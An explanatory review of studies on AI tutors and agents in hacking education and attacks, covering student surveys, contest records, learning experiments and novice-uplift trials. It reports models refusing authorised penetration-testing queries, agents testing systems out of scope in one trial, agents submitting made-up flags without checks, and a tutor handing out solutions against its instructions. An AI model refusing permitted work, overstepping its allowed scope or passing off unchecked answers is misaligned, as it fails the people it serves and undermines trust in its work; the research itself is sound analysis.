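In a survey at the end of the 2025 semester, 293 of the participants said they had used SENSAI. The other 16 said they had never used it, although the logs recorded them using it. The users' opinions were lukewarm. About 56% agreed that it had helped them understand course concepts, 52% that it had helped them complete challenges, 49% that it had helped them find and fix bugs, and 46% that it had helped when they were confused.

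These numbers are well below those in the earlier, much smaller SENSAI survey, where 83% agreed that the tutor helped them learn. The gap is more likely due to who answered than to the slight differences in the questions. The later figures are more trustworthy because about 40% of the class responded, with a little extra course credit on offer, compared with only about 1.5% of users in the earlier survey.

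Students who compared SENSAI with human teaching assistants mostly preferred the humans. Of these students, 61% rated SENSAI worse for clearing up confusion and 58% rated it worse for understanding concepts. It came closest on finding bugs, where 50% rated it worse. Students liked that it was always available. Some were working late at night, and a few said they felt less judged asking a machine a simple question.

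More than half of the respondents (57.3%) said they had stopped using SENSAI or cut back. The most common complaint in their written answers was that it got worse as the challenges got harder, which many noticed around the fifth to seventh modules. "The modules just became too complicated for it," one student wrote. Others complained that it repeated itself or was confidently wrong. Students who used the tutor more proactively didn't rate it any higher, so Tompkins and colleagues think the complaints reflect real limits of the tutor and not just poor use.

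However, SENSAI ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The complaint that it couldn't cope with hard material doesn't apply to current models, which do far better on such exercises. Even with the 2025 Claude models that Tang and colleagues tested, an agent reached a score that would have placed second among the human teams at their contest.

A stronger model wouldn't necessarily make the tutor good at teaching hard material, though. The instruction to guide without solving may be part of the problem. A tutor can break an easy challenge into steps because it follows a known procedure. Hard challenges require exploration, and Tompkins and colleagues suggest that the tutor's guidance becomes more generic when there is less procedure to break down. In cryptography, turning an explanation into something the student can program may come close to revealing the answer. A model that can solve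 the challenge would at least stop giving wrong hints, but its hints would still have to help without giving too much away. Nobody has yet repeated the study with a current model, so it is unclear how much a stronger one would reduce students' dissatisfaction.

### One beginner with an agent

Both SENSAI and the contest assistant left students to do much of the work themselves. In a small case study from Klagenfurt, Austria, a beginner worked with an agent instead. Over almost a year, the student, an undergraduate with a background in systems engineering and no hacking experience, attempted five challenges from a national security contest. The agent, called CAI, mostly ran on two older Claude models.

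The student solved four of the five challenges. For comparison, the researchers surveyed people who had tried the contest's challenges, and 29 responded. The student was faster than the respondents' average on two of the solved challenges, taking one hour against 2.3 on one and four hours against 7.7 on the other. The student was slightly slower on a third. On the fourth, the agent couldn't use a debugging tool properly, so the student did part of the work by hand and took seven hours, against an average of 1.8. The student had not solved the fifth challenge after ten hours and 20 attempts. The student made more attempts than the average respondent on every challenge, usually at a quicker pace.

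These averages are a weak basis for comparison because only 4 to 18 respondents had tried each challenge, and they reported their times from memory. One person's 18 hours accounts for much of the 7.7-hour average that the student beat. The survey recorded whether respondents had ever used AI in penetration testing, but not whether they had used it on these challenges. The comparison group may therefore have had AI help too, so it is impossible to tell how much the agent added.

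The student also co-authored the study, which began as their bachelor's thesis. Someone who keeps notes on their own work for many months can report things no log would show, such as finding hacking contests intimidating at first and later seeing them as something a person can learn. The researchers also waited to publish until the student had graduated, so that the student was free of pressure from a supervisor. But the student knew what was being studied, chose when to keep trying, and supplied the personal reflections on which the study's conclusions about learning are based. The agent's makers also helped with early access and documentation.

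This single case shows that a beginner with a solid technical background could solve four puzzles written for a national contest, using an agent that is now out of date. It doesn't show how many other beginners could do the same, and a student without that background might have got stuck much earlier. The beginner in this case reported being able to do beginner-level tasks without the agent by the end, but did not take a test without it.

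## Does solving exercises with AI build skill?

A student who solves an exercise with AI may still be unable to solve a similar one alone, and a self-report like the Austrian beginner's in *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (2026) cannot establish whether the student could. Researchers have long distinguished performance, which is how well people do during practice, from learning, which is what they can still do afterwards. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that most data on AI use covers only performance. Online platforms record huge numbers of people completing tasks, but the records don't show whether those people are gaining skill. Experiments can, but only for much smaller groups.

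### What a test of skill would need

In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles without AI, practised in a phase where AI help could be available, then solved more puzzles without it. People asked for help more often when asking cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was gone.

A teacher could test whether an AI tutor builds hacking skill by giving one to a randomly chosen half of a class for a few weeks, while the other half worked on the same exercises with the usual help. Everyone would then attempt exercises under supervision and without AI, and again some weeks later. Both sets of exercises would have to be new, because students can remember old solutions. Examiners would also need to give marks for partial progress, since a flag only shows complete success.

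Such a trial wouldn't need to be very large. Two groups of about 250 students would give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.25 standard deviations, which would move a student from the middle of the class to about the 60th percentile. Arizona State's introductory course enrolls more than enough students every term. To be fair, the teacher could give half the students the tutor for the first topic and the other half the tutor for the second.

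Nobody appears to have published a trial like this. Tompkins and colleagues wrote in early 2026 that no earlier work had focused on how security students use AI tutors and perform with them, and their own study had no group without the tutor. The evidence on hacking skill therefore comes mostly from contest records.

### The sudden change in picoCTF

The largest set of records comes from picoCTF, an online contest that Carnegie Mellon University has run since 2013 and that many school students enter. In *Skill or Shortcut?*, Kearns, Jones and colleagues (2026) compared its results over six years. Across hard challenges, the median time from the contest's opening to the first correct flag was 40 to 340 minutes in each of the first five years and 5 minutes in 2026. The share of the field that solved a typical hard challenge rose from 5–7% to more than 18%. The top 50 teams solved every challenge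 and tied on points.

| Year | Length | Hard challenges solved by teams ranked 6–50 | Points between 1st and 50th | Top teams finished within 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 14 days | 71% | 5,150 | 0% |
| 2022 | 14 days | 92% | 1,000 | 0% |
| 2023 | 14 days | 79% | 1,800 | 4% |
| 2024 | 14 days | 88% | 1,500 | 6% |
| 2025 | 10 days | 81% | 1,500 | 0% |
| 2026 | 10 days | 100% | 0 | 18% |

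The five-minute figure mainly describes the fastest players. A handful of the 2,978 teams in the 2026 contest could have lowered the median by themselves if they ran good agents. The solve rate and newcomers' results are better evidence of a broad change. Nearly half of active first-time players solved at least one hard challenge in 2026, compared with a fifth to a quarter in most earlier years.

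Kearns and colleagues couldn't see which tools players used. They infer that AI was the main cause, partly by arguing against three other explanations:

- **Easier challenges.** They say the difficulty stayed the same.
- **Leaked flags.** Leaks usually produce late bursts of solutions from weaker players, whereas in 2026 the speed-up began as soon as the contest opened and reached the very top of the field.
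- **Stronger players.** They would expect an influx of talent to raise everyone's results, but returning players improved their rankings less often than before.

The reply about leaks is persuasive. The reply about difficulty relies on the organisers' own judgement, which they support by saying that similar challenges once took days to get a first solve. That is hard to reconcile with their other figures, which show a median first solve of less than six hours in every earlier year. The reply about stronger players fails because strong newcomers would push returning players down the rankings, which is what Kearns and colleagues observed.

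The organisers also shortened the contest from 14 days to 10, but they did so in 2025, a year before the jump, and a shorter contest should make it harder to solve everything. AI remains the most likely cause, particularly since agents could by then solve many challenges of this kind on their own. This explains how players probably got their flags, but it doesn't show what they learned.

### Why returning players fell behind

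Kearns and colleagues come closest to measuring learning by tracking people who competed more than once. Of 800 players who competed in 2021 and returned in 2022, 84% scored in a higher percentile the second time. Of 3,824 players whose second contest came after 2023, only 41% did. Kearns and colleagues suggest that some of the later players may have relied on AI without developing the skill their scores were meant to reflect.

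A percentile is a poor measure of learning because it cannot rise for everyone. Suppose a player beats 60 out of 100 people one year. The next year the player has learned a lot and solves two more challenges, but 30 of the people they would have beaten now use agents and finish ahead of them. The player beats only 30 people and counts as having gotten worse. If newcomers gained the most from AI, returning players would drop in the rankings even if AI had not harmed their own learning.

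The baseline is also weak because the 84% comes from a single pair of years, and the organisers expanded both the challenge set and the beginner track in 2022. If the larger track attracted more beginners, returning players' percentiles would have risen even if they had learned nothing.

Kearns and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger field explains part of the gap, and that the later group probably included less specialised players. They think the gap, at 43 percentage points, is too large to be explained by the stronger field alone. That may be right, but they don't estimate how large a gap a stronger field would produce. They also report that fewer returning players improved on hard challenges. If that result counts challenges solved, it could avoid the problem with percentiles, but they give no figures for it.

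A preliminary part of the same paper gives more direct evidence that some players weren't checking their AI's work. In 2026, the platform logged some players submitting wrong flags faster and in greater numbers than a person could by hand. Several players then contacted the organisers. Their agents had copied made-up flags from websites that supposedly listed the real ones and submitted them without any check. Some of these players were contesting a disqualification and said they hadn't meant to cheat, while others wanted the organisers to get the fake flags taken down.

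These players had delegated so much of the work that they didn't know where their answers came from. The paper does not report how many there were, and people who complain about a disqualification are not a random sample. Players who used an agent carefully and learned from it would not show up in this evidence.

### A comparison with supervised contests

Competitive programming is a better comparison because some of its contests ban AI and supervise contestants. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026) followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, an open practice and contest site with no effective limit on AI, from 2018 to 2025. It also linked some of them to two supervised contests, the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC) and the International Olympiad in Informatics.

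Yao couldn't observe AI use either, so Yao looked for signs of it in practice records: more problems solved at the first attempt, fewer attempts per problem and fewer quick retries. Among users who did not appear in the supervised contests, those with signs one standard deviation stronger gained about 18 fewer rating points after ChatGPT's release, or roughly 6% of the average gain. The link was smaller and not statistically significant among users who did appear in those contests. For ICPC competitors who had started in the AI era, a larger shift towards these signs was associated with higher team scores, although the result was just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

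Yao interprets the results to mean that some people use AI in place of practice and others use it to practise better, and that supervised qualifying rounds let through mostly the second group. This fits the data, but a programmer who is simply getting better also solves more problems at the first attempt, and the Codeforces ratings come from contests where players could use AI. Still, unlike picoCTF, the study has a score that players earned without AI.

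### When the AI supplies the answers

Experiments can avoid the guesswork about who used AI, and the one closest to hacking is about programming. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library new to all of them. A random half could use an AI assistant that would write the whole solution on request. Everyone then took a 27-point quiz without AI. The AI group scored 4.15 points lower, a large difference of 0.74 SD, and did not finish the tasks significantly faster.

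The gap was widest on questions about debugging. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and learned from fixing them. This matters for hacking courses, where students spend much of their time working out why an attempt failed. In the AI group, the four people who repeatedly got the assistant to troubleshoot or check their code averaged 24% on the quiz and took longer than any other group. The seven who asked only about concepts and fixed their own errors averaged 65%.

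The result is worrying because Arizona State's students used their tutor for checking and fixing work more than for anything else. However, the programmers chose how to use the assistant, and four people are far too few to settle the question. SENSAI is also instructed to guide students instead of fixing their work, though it doesn't always do so.

The experiment also shows why a test without AI needs supervision. In a pilot, 35% of the group without AI used it anyway, and about a quarter still did after explicit warnings. Shen and Tamkin had to switch to another recruitment platform and record participants' screens.

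*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found worse unaided performance after an even shorter session. Adults solved 12 fraction problems, either alone or with an AI assistant that already had the answers. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. The AI group solved 57% of these, compared with 74% in the control group, and skipped nearly twice as many.

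That gap was probably inflated. The researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, but a weak participant with AI could pass that check by copying answers. In a second experiment, they based exclusions on a test given before the practice phase. The AI group then solved 71% and the control group 77%, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant. Participants who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65%, while those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group.

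Most participants could already do simple fractions, so they were not really learning a new skill, and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. Some of the drop may reflect lost patience after AI had made the work easy. Students who need to pass a course have more reason to keep trying, but patience also matters more in an exercise that takes hours.

Free access to a chatbot doesn't always reduce learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026), 211 undergraduates had up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. Those who could use AI scored 6.7 percentage points (0.27 SD) higher on a supervised test immediately afterwards. About three-quarters of the gain remained a week later.

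Most of these students used AI to explain concepts, and they spent more of their time reading and searching and less writing. The tests covered facts and mechanisms. A hacking student needs this knowledge too, such as how a website checks a password, but must then apply it through many failed attempts. The result is therefore encouraging for using AI to answer conceptual questions, but these made up less than a tenth of the queries at Arizona State.

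### Whether a tutor protects learning

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes an experiment in which nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school practised mathematics in four 90-minute sessions. The researchers randomly assigned classrooms to use a plain GPT-4 chatbot, a tutor based on the same model, or only books and notes. The tutor was instructed to give hints without the full answer, and teachers supplied it with the solutions and a list of common mistakes.

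During practice, the chatbot raised scores by 48% and the tutor by 127%. Students then took an exam without help. Those who had practised with the chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had used only books, while the tutor group scored about the same as those who had used only books.

An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, includes the underlying scores. Students who practiced with books averaged 0.321 out of 1 on the exam, and the chatbot lowered scores by 0.054, or about 0.19 SD. The tutor's estimated effect was −0.004, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.03 to +0.02. The tutor more than doubled practice scores but had no detectable effect on what students could do alone. Students using SENSAI could likewise complete exercises at a high rate and learn no more than they would without it.

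Unlike the chatbot, the tutor held back answers and had the correct solutions. When asked for an answer, the chatbot was right only about half the time. Bastani and colleagues think students did worse mainly because they relied on the chatbot, not because its mistakes misled them. SENSAI is instructed to hold back answers but has no solutions to check its hints against.

The students also misjudged their own learning. Those with the chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better on the exam when they hadn't. The survey of SENSAI's users, in which just over half said it helped them understand the course, is therefore weak evidence that it did.

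Two more recent trials in real courses found that students learned more with AI. Google and Fab AI's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) reports a trial with 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms in Sierra Leone. For eight weeks, teachers in half the classrooms built about half their lessons around a tutoring mode of Gemini. Their students gained 0.258 standard deviations more than the others on tests written and run by an outside organisation (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488). Students who started out stronger benefited more.

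A larger trial also found a benefit. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, Li, Bray and colleagues (2026) asked teachers of applied science and mathematics courses to design AI tools for their own classes, and randomly chose which classes would start using them at once and which would wait a term. Among 7,200 students, the tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 SD (0.06 to 0.59) but had no detectable effect on engagement or satisfaction.

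Li and colleagues write that their result contradicts other major studies, in which students given generic chatbots or centrally designed AI tools did worse. One of those is the Turkish study, in which only students given the plain chatbot did worse.

| Experiment | Help during practice | Effect on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | Assistant that writes code on request | −0.74 SD |
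| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Assistant that has the answers | −0.20 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Plain chatbot | −0.19 SD |
| Bastani and colleagues | Tutor that gives hints | −0.01 SD |
| Contractor and Reyes | Any chatbot | +0.27 SD |
| Google and Fab AI | Teacher-led lessons with a tutor | +0.26 SD |
| Li and colleagues | Tools designed by the class's own teacher | +0.32 SD |

One possible reason for the differences is how much the teachers did. In Sierra Leone, they set the goals of each lesson, had students work in pairs and led a discussion afterwards. Li and colleagues credit their result to letting teachers design the tools. They may be right, but their trial compared classes that had these tools with classes that didn't, and no class received a centrally designed tool. The trial was also too small to show which of the teachers' many designs had worked.

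SENSAI resembles the tools in that trial in that teachers of the course built it. Its use looks less like the Sierra Leone lessons, because students mostly use it on their own when something breaks. Gemini asked guiding questions in 76.4% of its messages and gave direct solutions in 2.1%. In its final replies, which are not a fair sample, SENSAI rarely asked a probing question and gave away solutions far more often.

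Hacking also differs from mathematics in ways that could change the result. In the Turkish study, each exam problem closely matched one that the students had just practised. A new hacking challenge often contains a different kind of flaw, so a student who has learned only a procedure may not get far. Several experiments suggest that plain chatbots that hand over solutions harm learning, and they would probably do so in a hacking course too. The trials of tutors described here found either no detectable effect or a gain. The gains came where teachers planned the lessons or designed the tools, so it is hard to predict how a tutor would affect students who use it alone.

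A college that cannot hire enough teaching assistants may care more about how an AI tutor compares with a human one. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned students preparing for the GRE, a US graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that the AI and human tutors produced equivalent learning gains. This suggests AI can replace some human tutoring for a standardised test, but the questions on such a test are far more predictable than those in a hacking course.

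### How courses and contests are changing

The simplest response is to let students practise with AI and then test them without it. According to Yao, a 2026 committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology suggested allowing unrestricted AI use on assignments in courses whose main assessment prohibits AI. A hacking course could do this with a supervised exam on locked-down computers. Arizona State's course would have to change a lot, because most of its grade comes from challenges that students solve on their own.

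Teachers can also ask students to explain their solutions. Kearns and colleagues recommend written or oral explanations, and are developing challenges that require players to describe their method and its limits. A chatbot can write an explanation as easily as it can find a flag, so oral explanations are much harder to fake than written ones. But they take a lot of staff time. Ten minutes with each of 1,000 students adds up to 167 hours, and a course that large probably adopted an AI tutor because it was short of staff.

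The picoCTF organisers plan to keep their global scoreboard but rely on it less as evidence of what individuals have learned. They want to move serious comparison to classrooms and clubs, where people can see how others work and agree on rules about AI. They are also developing badges for learners who progress through a long series of challenges, and argue that a sustained record is better evidence than one contest. But an AI agent can also work through a series, so a badge would have the same weakness as the scoreboard unless learners do some of the challenges under supervision.

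Other organisers have made AI part of the contest. In 2025, Hack The Box ran an event in which teams of AI agents competed alongside human teams, and some contest platforms now let organisers allow or restrict AI. The contest run by Xi and colleagues has separate tracks for classes, general entrants and experts, with different amounts of time and support. In 2025, solved challenges counted for 30% of the score, creativity in designing prompts and agents for 50%, and the final presentation for 20%. Teams that built autonomous systems could earn a bonus for a detailed record of the system's steps, even if the system solved no challenges.

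These rules reward people for understanding the tools they build, which is a useful skill. But a student could build an excellent agent for breaking weak encryption while knowing little about encryption. Xi and colleagues did not test whether participants could later solve similar challenges alone.

A newer kind of exercise asks students to judge AI output that may be wrong. *Aware but Unprepared* (2025) presents Bifröst, a classroom system that assesses how well students handle insecure code written by AI, then gives each student feedback on the flaws. It assesses more than whether students trust such code, because a student can be suspicious of AI in general and still miss a specific flaw. Carnegie Mellon is building a similar track in which students will learn to limit what an agent may do, test it and notice when it has failed, which the players with the fake flags did not do. Students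 will still need ordinary debugging skills for this, the skills that suffered most when people learned with AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

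## How much does AI help novices attack systems, compared with experts?

A person who learns nothing from AI may still be able to use it to complete an attack. How worrying this is depends partly on whether AI helps novices or experts more. If it mainly helps novices, more people become capable of attacks, whereas if it mainly helps experts, people who were already capable can do more.

The same results can suggest that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts or widens it, depending on the measure. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate on a task from 10% to 20% and experts' from 50% to 75%. Novices' rate has doubled while experts' has risen by only half, so AI appears to narrow the gap. But the difference between the groups has grown from 40 to 55 percentage points. Studies of AI and hacking report both ratios and percentage points, so their headline findings can conflict even when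 their data are consistent.

### An early comparison at Meta

*CYBERSECEVAL 3* (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024) compared 31 offensive security experts at Meta with 31 colleagues who had technical backgrounds but no security expertise. Everyone spent an hour attacking a practice machine with the help of search engines, then an hour attacking a different machine of similar difficulty, this time with Meta's Llama 3 405B model as a chatbot. The researchers divided each attack into phases, such as finding a weakness and exploiting it, and counted how many each person completed.

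With the chatbot, novices completed 22% more phases and experts 6% fewer. Neither change was statistically significant, and no novice completed every phase of either attack. AI might seem to have narrowed the gap between novices and experts, but participants always worked without it in the first hour and with it in the second. Novices probably learned more than experts from the first hour's practice, so they might have improved more even without AI.

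Some of the experts were unimpressed. One joked that the AI was "as bad as I am" at these machines.

### RAND's randomised trial

Aguirre and colleagues avoided the practice problem by randomly assigning who got AI. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, commissioned the trial from RAND, which ran it from September 2025 to January 2026. Half of the 157 participants had no AI, and the other half could use leading models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

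The trial studied attackers below expert level, so it compared novices with more technical participants. Sperisen and colleagues report that some of the technical participants had a cybersecurity background, and that people had eight hours to work and used the models as chatbots. Low-skilled attackers who depend on other people's code are often called script kiddies. *Script Kiddie Uplift*, by Che, Poveda and colleagues, introduces a benchmark for studying how AI-written code helps them.

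Participants attempted three attack chains, which are sequences of steps that must all succeed for an attack to reach its goal. The exercises covered network operations, exploiting operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. In most cases, Aguirre and colleagues found no statistically significant uplift from AI in completing a whole chain, for novices or for technical participants.

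Nearly everyone failed the more difficult chains, with or without AI, so the uplift in completion had to be close to zero. This shows that the chatbots of 2025 could not get people like these participants through a hard operation in a working day, though they may still have helped with individual steps.

The easiest chain gave a more suggestive result. AI raised completion by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants.

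### Why 18 points can be statistically insignificant

A gap of 18 points sounds large, but chance alone can produce one in small groups. Suppose 40 novices work with AI and 40 without, and 43% of the first group finish compared with 25% of the second. (These numbers are invented, but if half of RAND's participants were novices, its groups would have been about this size.) The standard error of the gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance from one trial to the next, is

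√(0.43 × 0.57 / 40 + 0.25 × 0.75 / 40) ≈ 0.104,

or 10.4 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so it runs from about −2 to 38 points. Because the interval includes zero, the gap is not statistically significant.

But the interval also includes 38 points, which would be alarming, so the trial in this example would leave open almost everything from no uplift to a very large one. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true uplift of 18 points, it would need about 105 novices in each group.

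Showing that novices gained more than technical participants is even harder, because the comparison combines the uncertainty of both estimates. If 55% of 40 technical participants finished with AI and 50% of another 40 finished without it, the novices' uplift would be 13 points higher than theirs, with an interval from about −17 to 43. A trial would need about 430 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,700 altogether, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. Aguirre and colleagues are right to call their evidence of higher uplift among novices "limited".

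### Speed among those who finish

Among people who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster. These differences were also not statistically significant. Comparing only finishers is another weakness, because AI can change who finishes.

In the invented trial, 10 of the 40 novices without AI finish. Suppose they take four hours each. In the AI group, 10 similar people take two hours each, and another seven, who would have failed without AI, take seven hours each. These 17 finishers average about 4.1 hours, so the AI group looks slightly slower, even though AI halved the time for the stronger novices and helped seven more people finish.

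RAND's novices were still faster with AI, and the true speed-up may have been larger than 2.2 times. But the bias can also exaggerate a speed-up. If a chatbot's bad advice makes slower people give up, the remaining finishers will look faster as a group.

A safer method is to count how many people have finished by each hour and to keep those who failed in the total. After two hours in the example, 10 of the 40 people with AI have finished and nobody without it has. After seven hours, 17 people with AI and 10 without it have finished. Wan and colleagues plotted the phases of their attacks in a similar way.

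### Help with getting started

The novices in RAND's study gained most from AI on the first questions in the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this onboarding uplift, meaning help that gets a novice through the first steps of a task and keeps them going. They think AI gave people some combination of basic skills and motivation to continue, rather than simply making every step easier.

This is close to what a tutor does for a stuck beginner. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?*, an Austrian study with one beginner, similarly suggests that the agent helped by giving structure and an overview, which kept the student from being overwhelmed. Novices in Meta's study also reported less mental effort with the chatbot and felt they learned faster.

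AI help with getting started has little effect on whether people complete a whole attack chain. Suppose a chain has five steps and a novice has a 60% chance of passing each one, which gives about an 8% chance of passing all five. If AI makes the first step certain and changes nothing else, the chance of completing the chain rises only to about 13%. If AI instead raises the chance of passing each step to 70%, the chance of completing the chain rises to about 17%. A trial that counts only completed attacks could easily miss a tool that is excellent at getting people started.

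That help may matter more over months than over eight hours, because a student or criminal who gets past the first step can then practise the second. This is presumably why RAND advises companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

The pattern could also reflect who reaches the later questions. If AI gets weaker novices past the first questions, they attempt later ones that similar people in the other group never reach. This would lower the AI group's success rate among people attempting the later questions, even if AI helped with those too. Early questions are also likely to be easier for both models and people. The result is therefore good evidence that AI helps beginners start, but weaker evidence that it helps them only at the start.

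### What refusals did to the results

Half of the roughly 78 participants with AI had a model refuse to answer a query. Of those, 40% (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups. Aguirre and colleagues report that this made participants less efficient.

These people had permission to attack the practice systems, so the refusals were false positives, but the models had no reliable way to verify that permission. Students using an AI tutor can have the same trouble, since the underlying model may refuse a question their teacher assigned.

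The refusals also mean that RAND measured the uplift from chatbots with their safeguards on, and the uplift might have been higher without them. Comparing people who met refusals with those who didn't wouldn't show how much higher, because people who get further into an attack probably ask more suspicious-looking questions. Measuring the difference would take a trial that randomly assigns people to use the same model with or without its safeguards.

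### Understanding a program

The clearest gain for novices is in reverse engineering, a narrower task than attacking a system. In *Decompiling the Synergy*, Basque, Doria and colleagues (2026) recruited 24 self-described novices and 24 self-described experts. The novices had two years of experience on average and the experts had six, so the novices were hardly beginners in RAND's sense.

Each participant analysed two small programs, with AI help on one, chosen at random. The AI could summarise a section of code, suggest clearer names for its parts, look for vulnerabilities and answer questions. Participants could read the programs but not run them. They then explained in writing how to get the flag. The researchers scored each explanation out of 8 and divided the score by the minutes spent to get an understanding rate.

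Novices averaged 0.04 points per minute without AI and 0.07 with it, a statistically significant gain (p = 0.03). Basque and colleagues calculated the gain as about 98% from unrounded figures. Experts showed no significant gain. With AI, they spent less time on standard algorithms and more on code unique to the program.

The size of the novices' gain is doubtful. In a separate comparison of novices with experts, the same paper reports a rate of 0.06 for novices without AI. A rise from 0.06 to 0.07 would be about a sixth, not a doubling. The rate also favors people who stop early, since someone who earns 2 points in 20 minutes has a higher rate than someone who earns 5 points in an hour. Five of the 14 checkpoints across the two programs were for naming a known algorithm, and AI correctly named the functions that contained such algorithms 85% of the time, compared with 66% for people.

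Basque and colleagues also conclude that AI brought novices up to expert level, because they found no significant difference between novices with AI and experts. With 24 people in each group, this is weak evidence. *Humans vs. Machines* (Doria, De Rosa and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes some of the same researchers, explains that "a difference test cannot show that two groups are the same". It used a stricter test and found that the best 2026 agents, working alone, came within a point of the top human analysts on both programs.

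AI also didn't help all novices equally. The ten people with the highest understanding rates when using AI included five novices and five experts, while nine of the ten with the lowest rates were novices. The number of questions people asked the AI didn't distinguish the top ten from the bottom ten, but the top ten asked less often about long functions and mostly used the AI when they first looked at a piece of code.

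Bad advice from the AI was rare but wasted a lot of time. Three people reported a vulnerability that didn't exist after the AI had suggested it, and they spent more than three times the average time on that code. A summary from EURECOM, a French research institute involved in the study, makes the problem sound much more common, reporting that AI led people to pursue false ideas in about 20% of sessions. The paper reports mistakes in 20 of 96 written explanations, but half of those came from people working without AI.

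Participants who most often asked the AI to look for vulnerabilities tended to understand less. They may have asked because they were already stuck, but participants distrusted the vulnerability search more than any other feature. An attacker needs to both understand code and find its flaws, and the models of 2024 and 2025 were much better at explaining code than at finding flaws.

### Two stories from one contest

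Hack The Box's NeuroGrid contest in November 2025 was much larger and less controlled than these experiments. Over three days, 958 human teams and 120 teams using AI agents under human supervision tried at least one of 36 challenges. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reported that AI's advantage was largest among lower-ranked teams, but other coverage said AI hindered beginners.

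Both stories go back to the company's own figures. Hack The Box's *AI-Augmented vs Human-Only Cybersecurity Performance Benchmark Report* (2026) compares how many challenges teams solved and how quickly they solved them:

| Teams compared | AI teams' solve rate relative to human teams | AI teams' speed advantage |
|---|---|---|
| All | 3.2 times | 43% |
| Top 10% | 2.3 times | 186% |
| Top 5% | 1.69 times | 312% |

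AI teams' advantage in solving challenges shrinks towards the top of the rankings, while their advantage in speed grows. The claim that AI holds beginners back comes from a Hack The Box press release reporting that lower-performing AI teams were 12.5% slower. In the same release, Hack The Box says that AI helped lower-ranked teams solve "meaningfully more challenges".

These results are compatible because the company measured speed only among teams that had solved each challenge. AI may have helped weaker teams slowly solve challenges they would otherwise have failed, like the seven extra finishers in the invented trial. Hack The Box's explanation is different: weaker teams let their agents get stuck in unproductive loops. Both explanations could be true, and the published figures can't separate them.

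The solve rates are also weaker evidence than they seem that AI narrows the gap between novices and experts. If the best human teams solve half the challenges, AI teams can do at most twice as well, so the ratio between their solve rates has to shrink near the top. Hack The Box also grouped teams by their final ranking, which AI had already affected, so a team of beginners with an excellent agent might count as elite. If the company took the top 5% of AI teams and of human teams separately, its elite AI group had only six teams.

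Hack The Box got the 3.2 figure by dividing the AI teams' solve rate by the human teams' solve rate for each challenge, then averaging the ratios. A challenge that almost no human team solved therefore counts as much as an easy one. For example, if human teams solve one challenge 40% of the time and another 1% of the time, while AI teams solve them 60% and 5% of the time, the ratios are 1.5 and 5. These average 3.25, although the AI teams solve about 1.6 times as many challenges in total. In the actual results, among teams that solved at least one challenge, AI teams solved 27% of the challenges and human teams 16%, a ratio of about 1.7.

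Teams also chose whether to use AI. Setting up an agent for a contest takes some effort and knowledge, so the AI teams may have been more committed from the start. More than half of the human teams that tried a challenge solved none, compared with about a quarter of the AI teams. That gap probably reflects both the use of AI and people who left after a brief look.

Hack The Box also has a commercial interest. It sells security training and, in a report that includes the line "Stop Hiring Like It's 2025", advises companies to spend money on AI-assisted training. That doesn't make the data wrong, and the company also reports a result that doesn't favor using agents alone. The best human team solved all 36 challenges, while the best AI team solved only 32.

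A later brief, Hack The Box's *The AI-Accelerated Cyber Team*, argues that AI mainly speeds up people who are already skilled. In the company's 2026 contest for businesses, 17 of the top 25 teams had a registered agent account, compared with 16 of the next 75. The company acknowledges that this doesn't prove agents caused the better results. Strong teams may have adopted agents sooner.

### Agents in a randomised test

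In a more recent experiment, *Beyond Automation*, Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) matched 40 people in pairs, mainly by penetration testing experience. In each pair, one randomly chosen person could use an AI agent and the other could use no AI. Everyone had eight hours to test an identical practice network and report its weaknesses. Experts scored each weakness from 1 to 8 points according to severity.

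| Result | With the agent | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median score | 56.5 | 13 |
| Mean score | 65.95 | 26.75 |
| Highest score | 135 | 158 |
| People who found weaknesses on internal machines | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| People who tested something out of scope | 15 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

The person with the agent scored higher in 18 of the 20 pairs. The effect was so large that forty participants were enough for a clear result. The gain was much bigger than in RAND's trial, but the two studies differed in too many ways to say why. Yu and colleagues used an agent with a newer model, gave credit for partial success, and chose a model that rarely refused authorised testing tasks.

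The scores suggest that the agent somewhat narrowed the gap between novices and experts. The median score with the agent was more than four times the median without it, while the highest score came from someone working without AI. But these figures rank people by results, not experience, and the highest score in a group of 20 depends heavily on one person. People without AI also found 16 weaknesses that nobody with the agent found, 11 of them in the two most severe categories.

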